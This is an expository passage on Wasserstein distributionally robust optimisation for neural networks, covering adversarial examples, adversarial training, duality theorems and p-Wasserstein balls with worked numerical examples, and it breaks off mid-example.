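# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation for neural network predictions

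## Adversarial examples, uncertainty sets and distances between distributions

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation chooses a model, such as the parameters of a neural network, so that its average loss stays low on every probability distribution near the observed one. Two distributions are near each other here if one can be turned into the other by moving its examples a short distance on average. Researchers apply the method to neural networks mainly because small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer. They also use it because the data a network receives in use rarely follow the distribution of its training data exactly.

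A classifier maps an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, to one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ. An example z = (x, y) pairs an input with its correct label, and the loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the network does on that example. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when the network is confident in the correct label and large when it is confident in a wrong one.

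Ordinary training minimises the average loss,

min over θ of E_P₀[ ℓ(θ; Z) ],

where P₀ is the distribution that generates the examples. Nobody knows P₀, so in practice the empirical distribution takes its place, which puts probability 1/n on each of the n training examples. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation.

### Adversarial examples

A network can have a low average loss and still misclassify inputs very close to an example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r, where x is the original image and every pixel stays in its permitted range. They found a hardly visible change of this kind for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. The direction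 of the change matters, because random noise of the same size does not have this effect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data, so the errors are hard to attribute to chance in one training run.

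Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the effect down to the nearly linear behaviour of these networks in high dimensions. Take a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. If an attacker changes every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. No single input has changed by more than ε, yet the total effect grows with the number of inputs. The same reasoning gives a cheap attack on a neural network, the fast gradient sign method, which replaces x by

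x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; (x, y))).

Adversarial training defends against adversarial examples by generating them afresh during training and including their loss in the objective. For one MNIST network, it cut the error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it could not show how the network would perform against an attack that searched more thoroughly.

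### A fixed set around each example

Adversarial training began as a recipe. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the problem that the recipe approximately solves. Around every input they place an uncertainty set, the set of altered inputs that an attacker may choose from, and they minimise the average of the largest loss found there. If the set contains all points within distance ε, the objective is

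min over θ of E_P₀[ max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; (x + u, y)) ].

Their experiments measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel. The inner maximisation attacks a given network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. They approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves the result back into the uncertainty set if it has left it. They then update the parameters on the altered examples, as in ordinary training.

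An attack that respects this constraint is pointwise, since it may move every example by up to the same distance ε. If the true value of the objective is close to zero, no pointwise attack of that size can do much harm. The true value is hard to find because a neural network's loss is not a concave function of its input, so a gradient search may stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, without outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods will rarely find anything much worse, but it does not prove that nothing worse exists. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units, the most common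 building block at the time.

### A family of distributions

The alternative changes the object that the attacker controls. Instead of a set of inputs around each example, one fixes a family 𝒫 of probability distributions around P₀ and minimises the largest average loss over the family:

min over θ of sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ ℓ(θ; Z) ].

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call 𝒫 the ambiguity set. Its size determines how cautious the method is. If 𝒫 contains only P₀, the objective is the ordinary average loss. If it contains every distribution on the input space, the worst one places all its probability on the worst input, so the objective is the loss on that input. The useful choices of 𝒫 lie between these extremes. Early work admitted every distribution with a given mean and variance, but very different distributions can share both,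 so the set includes many that a large dataset would rule out. Later work admitted all distributions within some distance of the observed one, which requires a way to measure distance between distributions.

The Wasserstein distance starts from a transport cost c(z, z′), the price of moving example z to z′. The cost is never negative, and leaving an example where it is costs nothing. A common choice is the squared Euclidean distance between the inputs. A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (Z, Z′) in which Z follows P and Z′ follows Q. It amounts to a transport plan: for each location under P, it fixes how much probability goes to each location under Q. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand, with the coupling as the instruction for shovelling one into the shape of the other. Many plans achieve the same result at different prices,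 and the Wasserstein distance is the price of the cheapest,

W_c(P, Q) = inf over couplings of E[ c(Z, Z′) ].

Suppose the training data are three examples with the same label and one-dimensional inputs 0, 10 and 20, each with probability 1/3. The perturbed distribution puts probability 1/3 on each of 1, 11 and 25. The table compares two couplings under the squared-distance cost.

| Original input | First coupling moves it to | Cost | Second coupling moves it to | Cost |
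|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 121 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Average | | 9 | | 75.7 |

No plan is cheaper than the first, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 9.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P₀ contains every distribution P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ. Sinha and colleagues give the radius as the average cost, which is ρ = 9 in the example. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, instead use a distance to the power p as the cost and take the p-th root of the average, so their radius δ is in units of distance. The two radii are related by ρ = δ^p, and the example has p = 2 and δ = 3.

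A distributional attack is constrained only by this average. Suppose a classifier labels every input below 24 correctly and every input above 24 incorrectly. A pointwise attack with ε = 3 can move the third example only as far as 23, so all three predictions stay correct. A distributional attack with δ = 3 can leave the first two examples alone and move the third to 25. The average squared distance is then 25/3, or about 8.3, which is within the limit of 9, and accuracy drops to two thirds. Bai and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an attacker perturbs images near the decision boundary only slightly and uses the remaining allowance on images farther away.

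A coupling can also split an example and move only a small part of its probability a long way. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give a case in which all the data sit at 0, the loss at x is x², and the transport cost is the distance moved. With an average budget of 0.1, a tenth of the probability can move a distance of 1, or a thousandth can move a distance of 100. The average loss is 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second, and it grows without limit as a smaller fraction moves farther. If the cost is the squared distance instead, the same budget keeps the average loss at or below 0.1, because cost and loss grow at the same rate. A Wasserstein ball therefore gives useful protection only if the transport cost grows at least as fast as the loss at large distances.

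### Why changing a label usually costs infinity

The transport cost applies to whole examples, labels included. For classification, Sinha and colleagues set

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = c_x(x, x′) + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y′},

where c_x is the cost of changing the input and the last term is zero when the labels agree. A coupling that changes a label with any positive probability then has an infinite average cost, and no ball of finite radius admits it. The reason lies in the threat. An attacker who alters the pixels of a photograph of a cat does not alter the fact that it shows a cat. If relabelling were cheap, the worst distribution could raise the loss by attaching the label "dog" to untouched photographs of cats, and training against it would teach the network nothing about altered images.

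This choice also restricts the ball to distributions with exactly the class proportions of the original, since no probability can pass from one label to another. Data from a hospital with twice the share of sick patients lie outside the ball at every finite radius, and so does a dataset with mislabelled examples. Bai and colleagues note that a different distance would be appropriate in regression, where the label is a continuous quantity that may also be perturbed. Sinha and colleagues point out that an infinite cost can also confine an attacker to a small region of an image, if it applies to every change outside that region.

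### Moving examples and reweighting them

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the best-known rival measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a distribution P with probabilities pᵢ and a reference distribution with probabilities qᵢ it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to anything to which Q gives none. When Q is the empirical distribution, a Kullback-Leibler ball of finite radius can contain only distributions on the observed examples. It raises the weight of some and lowers the weight of others, and never introduces a new input.

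In the three-point example, changing the probabilities from one third each to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.06, while moving the middle input from 10 to 10.001 gives an infinite one. The squared-distance transport cost reverses this ranking. It is less than a millionth for the move but 25 for the reweighting, because probability must be moved the full distance between neighbouring examples. The reweighting therefore falls outside the Wasserstein ball of radius 9. A Wasserstein ball can describe adversarial examples, which are new inputs very close to old ones, but a Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample cannot. Reweighting may well be the better model if the concern is that some group of patients or customers is under-represented in the data.

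Kuhn and colleagues treat the set with KL(Q, P) ≤ r, where the sample comes first, as a different ambiguity set from the one with the arguments reversed. Its members must keep some probability on every observed example but may also place some on unseen inputs. The divergence does not depend on where those inputs lie. Shifting a share s of the probability off the sample, in equal proportion from every example, gives a divergence of −log(1 − s) whether the new inputs are near the observed examples or far from them.

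Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn add a statistical objection to Kullback-Leibler balls. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives each training example probability zero, so such a ball around the sample never contains it, however much data there is. A Wasserstein ball contains it with any chosen confidence, provided that the distribution has light tails and the radius is large enough. For inputs with m > 2 dimensions, the radius their theorem prescribes shrinks with the number of examples N like N^(−1/m). This is slow for images. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, 60,000 training images reduce this factor only from 1 to about 0.986. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the prescribed radius too conservative and recommend choosing it by cross-validation or resampling, and real images may behave better than the general bound. For image classifiers, the stronger reason to use a Wasserstein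 ball is that it describes perturbed inputs.

### A second use of the name

Some papers on adversarial examples apply the Wasserstein distance within a single image, treating pixel brightness as the mass and measuring how much of it the attacker moves and how far. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, cited in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), is one example. Each image still has its own fixed budget, so this is a pointwise attack with an unusually shaped uncertainty set. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure but can be a large one in Euclidean distance, since many pixel values change. In Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, the mass is probability and it moves between whole examples, so robustness in one sense does not by itself imply robustness in the other.

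### Origins

The method combines two older lines of work in operations research, whose history Kuhn and colleagues trace. In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. He chose the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. In 1973, A. L. Soyster proposed dropping probabilities and guarding against every parameter value in a set. This approach became robust optimisation, which had few followers until the late 1990s. Mądry and colleagues took the form of their objective from it. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal were the first to study balls defined by optimal transport, in 2007, for choosing investment portfolios. The resulting problems were hard to solve, and the standard approach relied on slow global search. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed in 2015 that for many loss functions,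 the worst average loss over a Wasserstein ball around the sample equals the value of a finite convex program, which standard software can solve.

That result does not apply to the loss of a deep network, which lacks the convex or concave structure that the reformulation needs. Bai and colleagues credit two 2017 works with bringing the approach to neural networks. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, by Staib and Jegelka, starts from the observation that adversarial training works against an adversary on the training set and makes it hard to reason about perturbations of unseen test data. In the other, Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed radius ρ with a penalty parameter γ, which sets the attacker's penalty per unit of transport cost.

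## The duality theorem: from a worst distribution to a price on each perturbation

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer cannot find the worst one by checking each one. A duality theorem replaces this problem with a separate maximisation for each example and a search over a single number, the penalty parameter γ. Sinha and colleagues base their training method for neural networks on this theorem, which researchers in operations research and applied probability had proved shortly before.

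### Two identities

Consider an attacker who starts from an example z, may move it anywhere, and pays γ for each unit of transport cost. The most that this attacker can achieve after payment is the robust surrogate

φγ(θ; z) = sup over z′ of { ℓ(θ; z′) − γ c(z, z′) }.

It is never smaller than the loss at z, because leaving the example alone costs nothing, and it falls or stays the same as γ grows. Sinha and colleagues state two identities about its average. The ball identity holds for any radius ρ > 0:

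sup over P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[ φγ(θ; Z) ] }.

The penalty identity holds for any fixed γ ≥ 0:

sup over all P of { E_P[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] − γ W_c(P, P₀) } = E_P₀[ φγ(θ; Z) ].

Both left-hand sides contain an unknown distribution P, but the right-hand sides contain only P₀. In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) see this as the theorem's practical value, because the modeller has chosen P₀ and can sample from it. If P₀ is the empirical distribution of n training examples, the average surrogate is the mean of n numbers, each from its own maximisation.

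### Why the penalty identity holds

The proof takes three steps. The first writes the left-hand side in terms of couplings. W_c(P, P₀) is the smallest average cost over all couplings of P₀ and P, and it enters with a minus sign, so for any P

E_P[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] − γ W_c(P, P₀) = sup over couplings of E[ ℓ(θ; Z′) − γ c(Z, Z′) ],

where Z is the original example and Z′ the perturbed one.

The second step bounds the expression inside the average for each pair (Z, Z′). By the definition of the surrogate, ℓ(θ; Z′) − γ c(Z, Z′) is at most φγ(θ; Z) for every Z′. The average over any coupling is therefore at most E_P₀[φγ(θ; Z)]. This holds for every P, so the left-hand side of the identity is at most the right-hand side.

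The third step constructs a distribution that comes as close to this bound as one likes. Take a small number τ > 0 and choose for every z a destination T(z) whose net value is within τ of the best:

ℓ(θ; T(z)) − γ c(z, T(z)) ≥ φγ(θ; z) − τ.

Moving each z to T(z) defines a coupling and a perturbed distribution, and their net value is at least E_P₀[φγ(θ; Z)] − τ. Since τ can be arbitrarily small, the two sides are equal. (If the surrogate is infinite on a set of examples with positive probability, the same construction gives net values as large as one likes.)

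The argument works because nothing restricts the distribution of Z′, so we can choose the best destination for each example independently. If the perturbed examples had to follow a given distribution, the choice for one example would limit the choices for the others.

If P₀ is continuous, the third step requires choosing a destination for uncountably many z at once, and T must be regular enough for the averages to be defined. Sinha and colleagues use a measurable selection theorem for this. With a finite training set, the difficulty disappears because there are only n choices to make.

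### From the penalty to the ball

Half of the ball identity follows in one line. If P lies in the ball, then γ(ρ − W_c(P, P₀)) is not negative, and adding it to the average loss gives

E_P[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] ≤ γρ + E_P[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] − γ W_c(P, P₀) ≤ γρ + E_P₀[ φγ(θ; Z) ].

So every γ gives an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. We still have to show that some γ makes the bound exact.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found a short way to do this. They treat the worst loss as a function V(ρ) of the radius. V does not decrease, since a larger ball contains the smaller one, and it is also concave. If one distribution lies within radius ρ₁ and another within radius ρ₂, an equal mixture of their transport plans moves P₀ to an equal mixture of the two distributions at an average transport cost of at most (ρ₁ +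 ρ₂)/2. The average loss of this mixture is halfway between the two losses, so V at the midpoint is at least the average of V(ρ₁) and V(ρ₂).

If V is finite, its concavity guarantees a straight line through (ρ, V(ρ)) that lies on or above the whole curve. Let γ be the slope of that line, so that V(r) ≤ V(ρ) + γ(r − ρ) for every radius r. Rearranging gives V(r) − γr ≤ V(ρ) − γρ. The largest value of V(r) − γr over all r is the value of the penalised problem, because for each P the penalty γr is smallest when r is the radius of the smallest ball containing P. By the penalty identity, this value is E_P₀[φγ(θ; Z)]. Hence γρ + E_P₀[φγ(θ; Z)] ≤ V(ρ), which together with the upper bound proves equality. If V is infinite, the upper bound makes the right-hand side infinite too.

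In this proof γ is the slope of the worst loss V as a function of the radius. It measures how much more loss the attacker could cause per unit of extra radius, much as a shadow price in economics measures the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. Because V is concave, γ falls as the radius grows.

The ball identity can fail at ρ = 0. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which all the data sit at 0, the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, and the cost is the distance moved. The worst-case loss is 0 when ρ = 0 but 1 for any positive ρ, because the attacker can then move all the data slightly away from 0. The right-hand side of the identity is 1 in both cases. A loss that counts misclassifications behaves the same way at an input exactly on the decision boundary, if the classifier labels that input correctly.

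### What each proof assumes

The published versions differ in the losses, transport costs and distributions they cover. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn work with a sample and with losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, which lets them derive a finite convex program. Blanchet and Murthy were interested in problems such as the probability that an insurer's reserves ever run out, where the random object is a whole path over time, so they prove duality for distributions on very general spaces. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) independently published a similar theorem a few days later in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Their proof constructs distributions that approach the worst case, whereas the earlier proofs infer the equality from general results in convex analysis.

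| Work | Transport cost | Loss | Centre of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | a norm | maximum of finitely many concave functions | a sample |
| Blanchet and Murthy | lower semicontinuous, zero only for no move | upper semicontinuous, finite average | any distribution |
| Gao and Kleywegt | a distance to the power p ≥ 1 | upper semicontinuous in the 2016 version | any distribution |
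| Sinha and colleagues | continuous | continuous | any distribution |
| Zhang and colleagues | any measurable cost, zero for no move | any measurable loss | any distribution that meets an interchange condition |

A function is upper semicontinuous if it takes the higher value wherever it jumps, and lower semicontinuous if it takes the lower one. An error count is upper semicontinuous if inputs on the decision boundary count as errors. The interchange condition in the last row, which is the third step of the proof above, requires the average of the best net values to equal the best average net value over all transport plans. Zhang and colleagues show that the identities hold for every positive γ and ρ if and only if this condition holds. It always holds for a sample.

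The cross-entropy of a neural network is a continuous function of the input, so only the assumption on the loss in the first row causes trouble for deep learning. Blanchet and Murthy state their theorem for finite costs, so it does not directly cover the infinite cost of changing a label. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) restates the theorem with infinite costs allowed, and the proof by Zhang and colleagues covers them too. When γ = 0, zero times infinity must count as infinity, since otherwise the penalty for changing a label would vanish. The surrogate for classification is then a maximum over inputs with the label fixed.

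*Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the duality to several transport costs, each with its own budget and its own multiplier in place of the single γ. If any of a move's transport costs is infinite, the move remains forbidden even when the multiplier for that cost is zero.

### A price instead of a distance

An uncertainty set fixes how far each example may move. A penalty fixes what a unit of movement costs, and each example then moves as far as is worthwhile. With the squared Euclidean cost and a differentiable loss, the best destination x′ of an input x satisfies

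x′ − x = ∇ₓ ℓ(θ; (x′, y)) / (2γ),

provided that it is not on the edge of the permitted range. The attacker keeps moving until the next small step costs as much as it adds to the loss. Examples end up far from their starting point where the loss is steep and barely move where it is flat. For cross-entropy, the loss is often steep at examples that the network already misclassifies, and these can travel a long way although moving them farther changes no prediction.

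Suppose the input is one-dimensional, the loss is linear with slope 3, and the transport cost is the squared distance. Let the budget be ρ = 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of δ = 0.2. Moving an example by u raises its loss by 3u and incurs a penalty of γu². The difference is largest at u = 3/(2γ), where the surrogate exceeds the original loss by 9/(4γ). The increase in the average loss is therefore at most 9/(4γ) + 0.04γ. The table gives this bound for four values of γ.

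| γ | Move | Surrogate minus loss | γρ | Bound on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The bound is smallest at γ = 7.5. Each example then moves by 0.2, which raises its loss by 0.6 and incurs a penalty of 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.3. The surrogate therefore exceeds the original loss by 0.3, and adding γρ = 0.3 brings the total increase to 0.6. A direct argument gives the same total. If the average squared move is at most 0.04, the average move is at most 0.2, so a loss with slope 3 can rise by at most 0.6 on average. At the other values of γ in the table, the bound is valid but too high, because the average squared move would be above or below 0.04.

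All examples move equally here because the slope is the same everywhere, and a pointwise attack with ε = 0.2 would raise the average loss by the same amount. Now suppose half of the examples have a label that gives the loss slope 1, and the other half have a label that gives it slope 7. With the same budget, the optimal γ is 12.5. The first group moves by 0.04 and the second by 0.28, so the average squared move is (0.0016 + 0.0784)/2 = 0.04, and the average loss rises by (0.04 + 1.96)/2 = 1. The pointwise attack would move every example by 0.2 and raise the average loss by only 0.8.

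Bai and colleagues arrive at the same numbers without duality. They note that most earlier work on neural networks relied on it, and they approximate the worst loss for small radii directly. For the 2-Wasserstein distance with Euclidean moves, their formula is

V ≈ average loss + δ · (E_P₀[ ‖∇ₓ ℓ‖² ])^(1/2),

with an error that shrinks faster than δ. The root mean square of the slopes 1 and 7 is 5, and 0.2 × 5 = 1. The formula is exact for losses that are linear in the input. For a curved loss it holds only near δ = 0, whereas the dual expression is exact at every positive radius, as long as someone can compute the surrogate.

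### The radius as an outcome

Sinha and colleagues do not search for the γ that belongs to a prescribed radius. They fix γ, minimise the average surrogate over θ, and accept whatever radius results. If Tγ(θ; z) denotes the best destination of z, the achieved radius on the training data is

ρ̂(θ) = E_P₀[ c(Z, Tγ(θ; Z)) ],

with P₀ the empirical distribution. This number is indeed the Wasserstein distance between the original and the perturbed data. If a cheaper plan led to the same perturbed distribution, its average net value would be higher than the average surrogate, which is impossible. At this radius the upper bound is also exact: γρ̂(θ) plus the average surrogate is the worst average loss in the ball of radius ρ̂(θ), and the perturbed training set attains it.

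The achieved radius ρ̂ depends on the model as well as on γ. At γ = 7.5, a loss with slope 3 gives ρ̂ = 0.04. If training flattens the loss to a slope of 1, the examples move by only 0.067 at the same γ, and ρ̂ falls by a factor of nine to about 0.0044. Two networks trained with the same γ may therefore be protected over balls of very different sizes, and a smaller ρ̂ may indicate a flatter, more stable network. Their surrogate losses therefore don't show which network has the lower worst loss at a common radius. The value of γ also depends on units. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared distance by 65,025, so γ must shrink by the same factor to leave the problem unchanged.

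A user who does need a particular radius ρ can adjust γ. The dual objective γρ + E_P₀[φγ] is convex in γ, and where it has a derivative, the derivative is ρ minus the average transport cost of the perturbed examples. If that average is above ρ, γ is too low, and if it is below ρ, γ is too high. Gao and Kleywegt construct their worst-case distributions from this first-order condition. Blanchet and Murthy add that a worst distribution, where one exists, has an average transport cost of exactly ρ whenever the best γ is positive. If the best γ is zero, ρ is large enough to move every example to a point where the loss is highest.

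Some radii do not result from any fixed price. Take again the three equally likely inputs 0, 10 and 20, and the classifier that is correct below 24 and wrong above it, with a budget of ρ = 9 under the squared distance. Let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Reaching the boundary costs 576, 196 and 16 from the three inputs. An example moves there if γ times its cost is below 1 and stays where it is if the product is above 1. Blanchet and Murthy derive the corresponding surrogate for any closed set of bad outcomes:

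φγ(x) = max{ 0, 1 − γ · (lowest cost of reaching the set from x) }.

At any price between 1/196 and 1/16, only the input 20 moves, and the achieved radius is 16/3, or about 5.3. The attack uses the full radius of 9 only when the price is exactly 1/196, where moving the input 10 brings no net gain or loss. The dual objective is then 9/196 + (1/3)(180/196) = 69/196, so the worst error rate is 35.2% and the worst accuracy 64.8%. The attack that achieves this moves all of the third example's probability and 5.6% of the second's. This agrees with a general result of Gao and Kleywegt for N data points. If a worst distribution exists, there is one in which at most one example's probability is split between two destinations, so it occupies at most N + 1 points.

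For a deep network, each surrogate is still hard to compute, because a gradient search can miss the best z′ and return a value too small to serve as an upper bound. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by choosing γ large enough, relative to the curvature of the loss, that the penalised loss has a single peak.

### How the cost shapes the surrogate

If the transport cost in the linear example is the distance instead of its square, moving an example by u raises its loss by 3u and incurs a penalty of γ|u|. When γ is at least 3, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the surrogate equals the loss. When γ is below 3, the gain minus the penalty grows without limit as u increases, so the surrogate is infinite. The dual therefore minimises γρ over γ ≥ 3. With a budget of ρ = 0.2, the minimum is at γ = 3 and the increase is 0.6, the same as before. At γ = 3, the gain from any move to the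 right equals its penalty, so γ no longer determines which examples move or how far. A worst distribution may move all examples by 0.2, or one in a thousand by 200.

The same holds for any loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance. If γ is at least L, the surrogate equals the loss, so training on it with a fixed γ above L is ordinary training. At lower values of γ, the surrogate stays finite for images because pixel values have a bounded range, but with a linear loss each example jumps to the edge of that range. Penalising squared distance instead avoids this all-or-nothing behaviour. Small moves then add almost no penalty and each further step adds more than the last, so the examples settle at intermediate distances that vary smoothly with γ.

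Gao and Kleywegt describe the general case with a growth rate κ, the limiting ratio of the increase in loss to the transport cost as the perturbed point moves far away. The surrogate is infinite for every γ below κ. For a linear loss, κ is the slope if the cost is the distance and zero if it is the squared distance. In the earlier example with the loss x² and all data at 0, κ is 1 under the squared distance but infinite under the plain distance, so in the second case the surrogate is infinite for every γ.

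The choice of norm determines how a perturbation spreads over an image. Suppose the loss is linear in the pixels, and let g be the vector of its slopes. Under the squared Euclidean cost, each pixel moves in proportion to its own slope, and the surrogate exceeds the loss by ‖g‖₂²/(4γ), where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of g. The squared ∞-norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel. Once one pixel has moved by t, the others can also move by t without increasing the norm, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount in the direction of its slope's sign. The surrogate then exceeds the loss by ‖g‖₁²/(4γ), where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. This is the direction used by the fast gradient sign method, but the step size, ‖g‖₁/(2γ), varies from image to image. Sinha and colleagues warn that this surrogate is harder to compute, because subtracting the squared ∞-norm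 does not curve the objective downwards in every direction. They use a heuristic algorithm for it, and their convergence guarantee no longer applies.

An infinite cost rules out a perturbation. If changes outside one patch of an image have infinite cost, for instance, the surrogate maximises only over the pixels in that patch. If the cost is zero up to distance ε and infinite beyond it, the surrogate is the largest loss in the uncertainty set, whatever γ is, and its average is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. The cost can also be asymmetric, so that darkening a pixel has a lower cost than brightening it. Because the proof assumes so little about c, researchers can also define the cost on a network's internal features or add an attribution distance to it.

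### Spreading the transport plan

A worst distribution for a finite sample sits on a handful of points, at most one more than the number of examples. Real perturbations are rarely so exact. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which also charges a transport plan for being too concentrated. The price of a coupling π becomes

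E_π[ c(Z, Z′) ] + η · KL(π, P₀ ⊗ ν).

The measure ν is a fixed reference measure on the possible destinations, such as ordinary volume. P₀ ⊗ ν pairs every original example with destinations spread according to ν, regardless of where the example started. The number η > 0 sets the strength of the second term. If ν is continuous, a plan that sends an example to a single point has infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence from P₀ ⊗ ν, so the plan must spread every example over a region.

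The proof of the penalty identity carries over with one change. Each example now chooses a whole distribution of destinations, and the best net value is no longer a maximum over points but

γη · log ∫ exp( (ℓ(θ; z′) − γ c(z, z′)) / (γη) ) dν(z′).

This expression is a smoothed maximum. Destinations with a high net value dominate the integral, but the others also contribute. For a continuous loss, the smoothed maximum approaches φγ as η goes to zero. The ball identity has the same form as before, with the smoothed maximum in place of φγ.

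In the linear example with slope 3, γ = 7.5 and ordinary length as ν, the best choice for each data point is a normal distribution centred 0.2 to the right of its starting point, with variance η/2. The average displacement is the same as before, but with η = 0.01 the destinations now scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

With the smoothing, one can estimate the integral by drawing random points near the example instead of searching for the best z′. Under the squared distance, this means adding normal noise of variance η/2 and averaging the exponential of the loss divided by γη. This requires no condition on the curvature of the loss. When η is small, however, a few rare draws with a high loss dominate the average, and finding them may take very many draws in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels. The smoothing also changes the set of distributions.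 If ν is continuous, the set contains no distribution concentrated on isolated points, so it excludes even the unperturbed training sample. The Sinkhorn version is a natural model of data that vary by diffuse noise around the observed examples, but the original surrogate more closely describes an attacker who picks one exact altered image.

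## Theorems comparing the Wasserstein ball with uncertainty sets

The duality theorem gives the worst average loss over a Wasserstein ball. In the objective of Mądry and colleagues, every example has its own uncertainty set. The two objectives are identical if the Wasserstein distance is the largest distance that any example moves. If it is an average over the examples instead, the worst average loss over the ball is at least as high as their objective at the same radius, and usually higher.

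### The p-Wasserstein distances

Let d(z, z′) be the distance between the inputs of two examples, with the usual infinite value if their labels differ. The distance with radius δ used so far for p = 2 has the same form for every finite exponent p ≥ 1:

W_p(P, Q) = ( inf over couplings of E[ d(Z, Z′)^p ] )^(1/p).

The limiting case p = ∞ uses the largest move instead of an average:

W_∞(P, Q) = inf over couplings of ess sup d(Z, Z′).

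The essential supremum, written ess sup, is the smallest number that the distance exceeds with probability zero. For a finite dataset, it is the maximum. In the earlier three-point example, where the inputs move by 1, 1 and 5, the Wasserstein distance is 7/3 for p = 1, 3 for p = 2 and 5 for p = ∞.

A higher exponent gives long moves more weight, so W_p never falls as p rises. At a fixed radius δ, the balls therefore shrink as p rises, so the p = 1 ball contains the p = 2 ball, which contains the p = ∞ ball. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses this ordering to compare attacks with certificates.

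Staib and Jegelka proved that the smallest of these balls gives back the pointwise objective:

sup over P with W_∞(P, P₀) ≤ δ of E_P[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] = E_P₀[ max over ‖u‖ ≤ δ of ℓ(θ; (x + u, y)) ].

Moving every example to the worst point of its own uncertainty set shows that the left side is at least as large as the right. No example moves farther than δ, so the resulting distribution lies in the p = ∞ ball. For the reverse inequality, any distribution in that ball has a coupling that pairs each of its examples with an original at most δ away. Each perturbed example therefore lies in the uncertainty set of its original, and its loss cannot exceed the maximum there. Splitting an original between several destinations cannot raise its average loss above this maximum, because they all lie in the same set.

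The first half of this argument works for every p. If no example moves farther than δ, the average of the p-th powers of the distances is at most δ^p, so the perturbed distribution lies in the p-Wasserstein ball of radius δ. The worst loss over that ball is therefore at least the pointwise worst loss at the same δ.

### How an attacker divides a shared budget

In a simple example, a classifier correctly labels four equally likely inputs at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 from the decision boundary. An input that reaches the boundary counts as an error. A pointwise attack with δ = 0.2 can bring only the first two inputs to the boundary, so accuracy falls to 50%.

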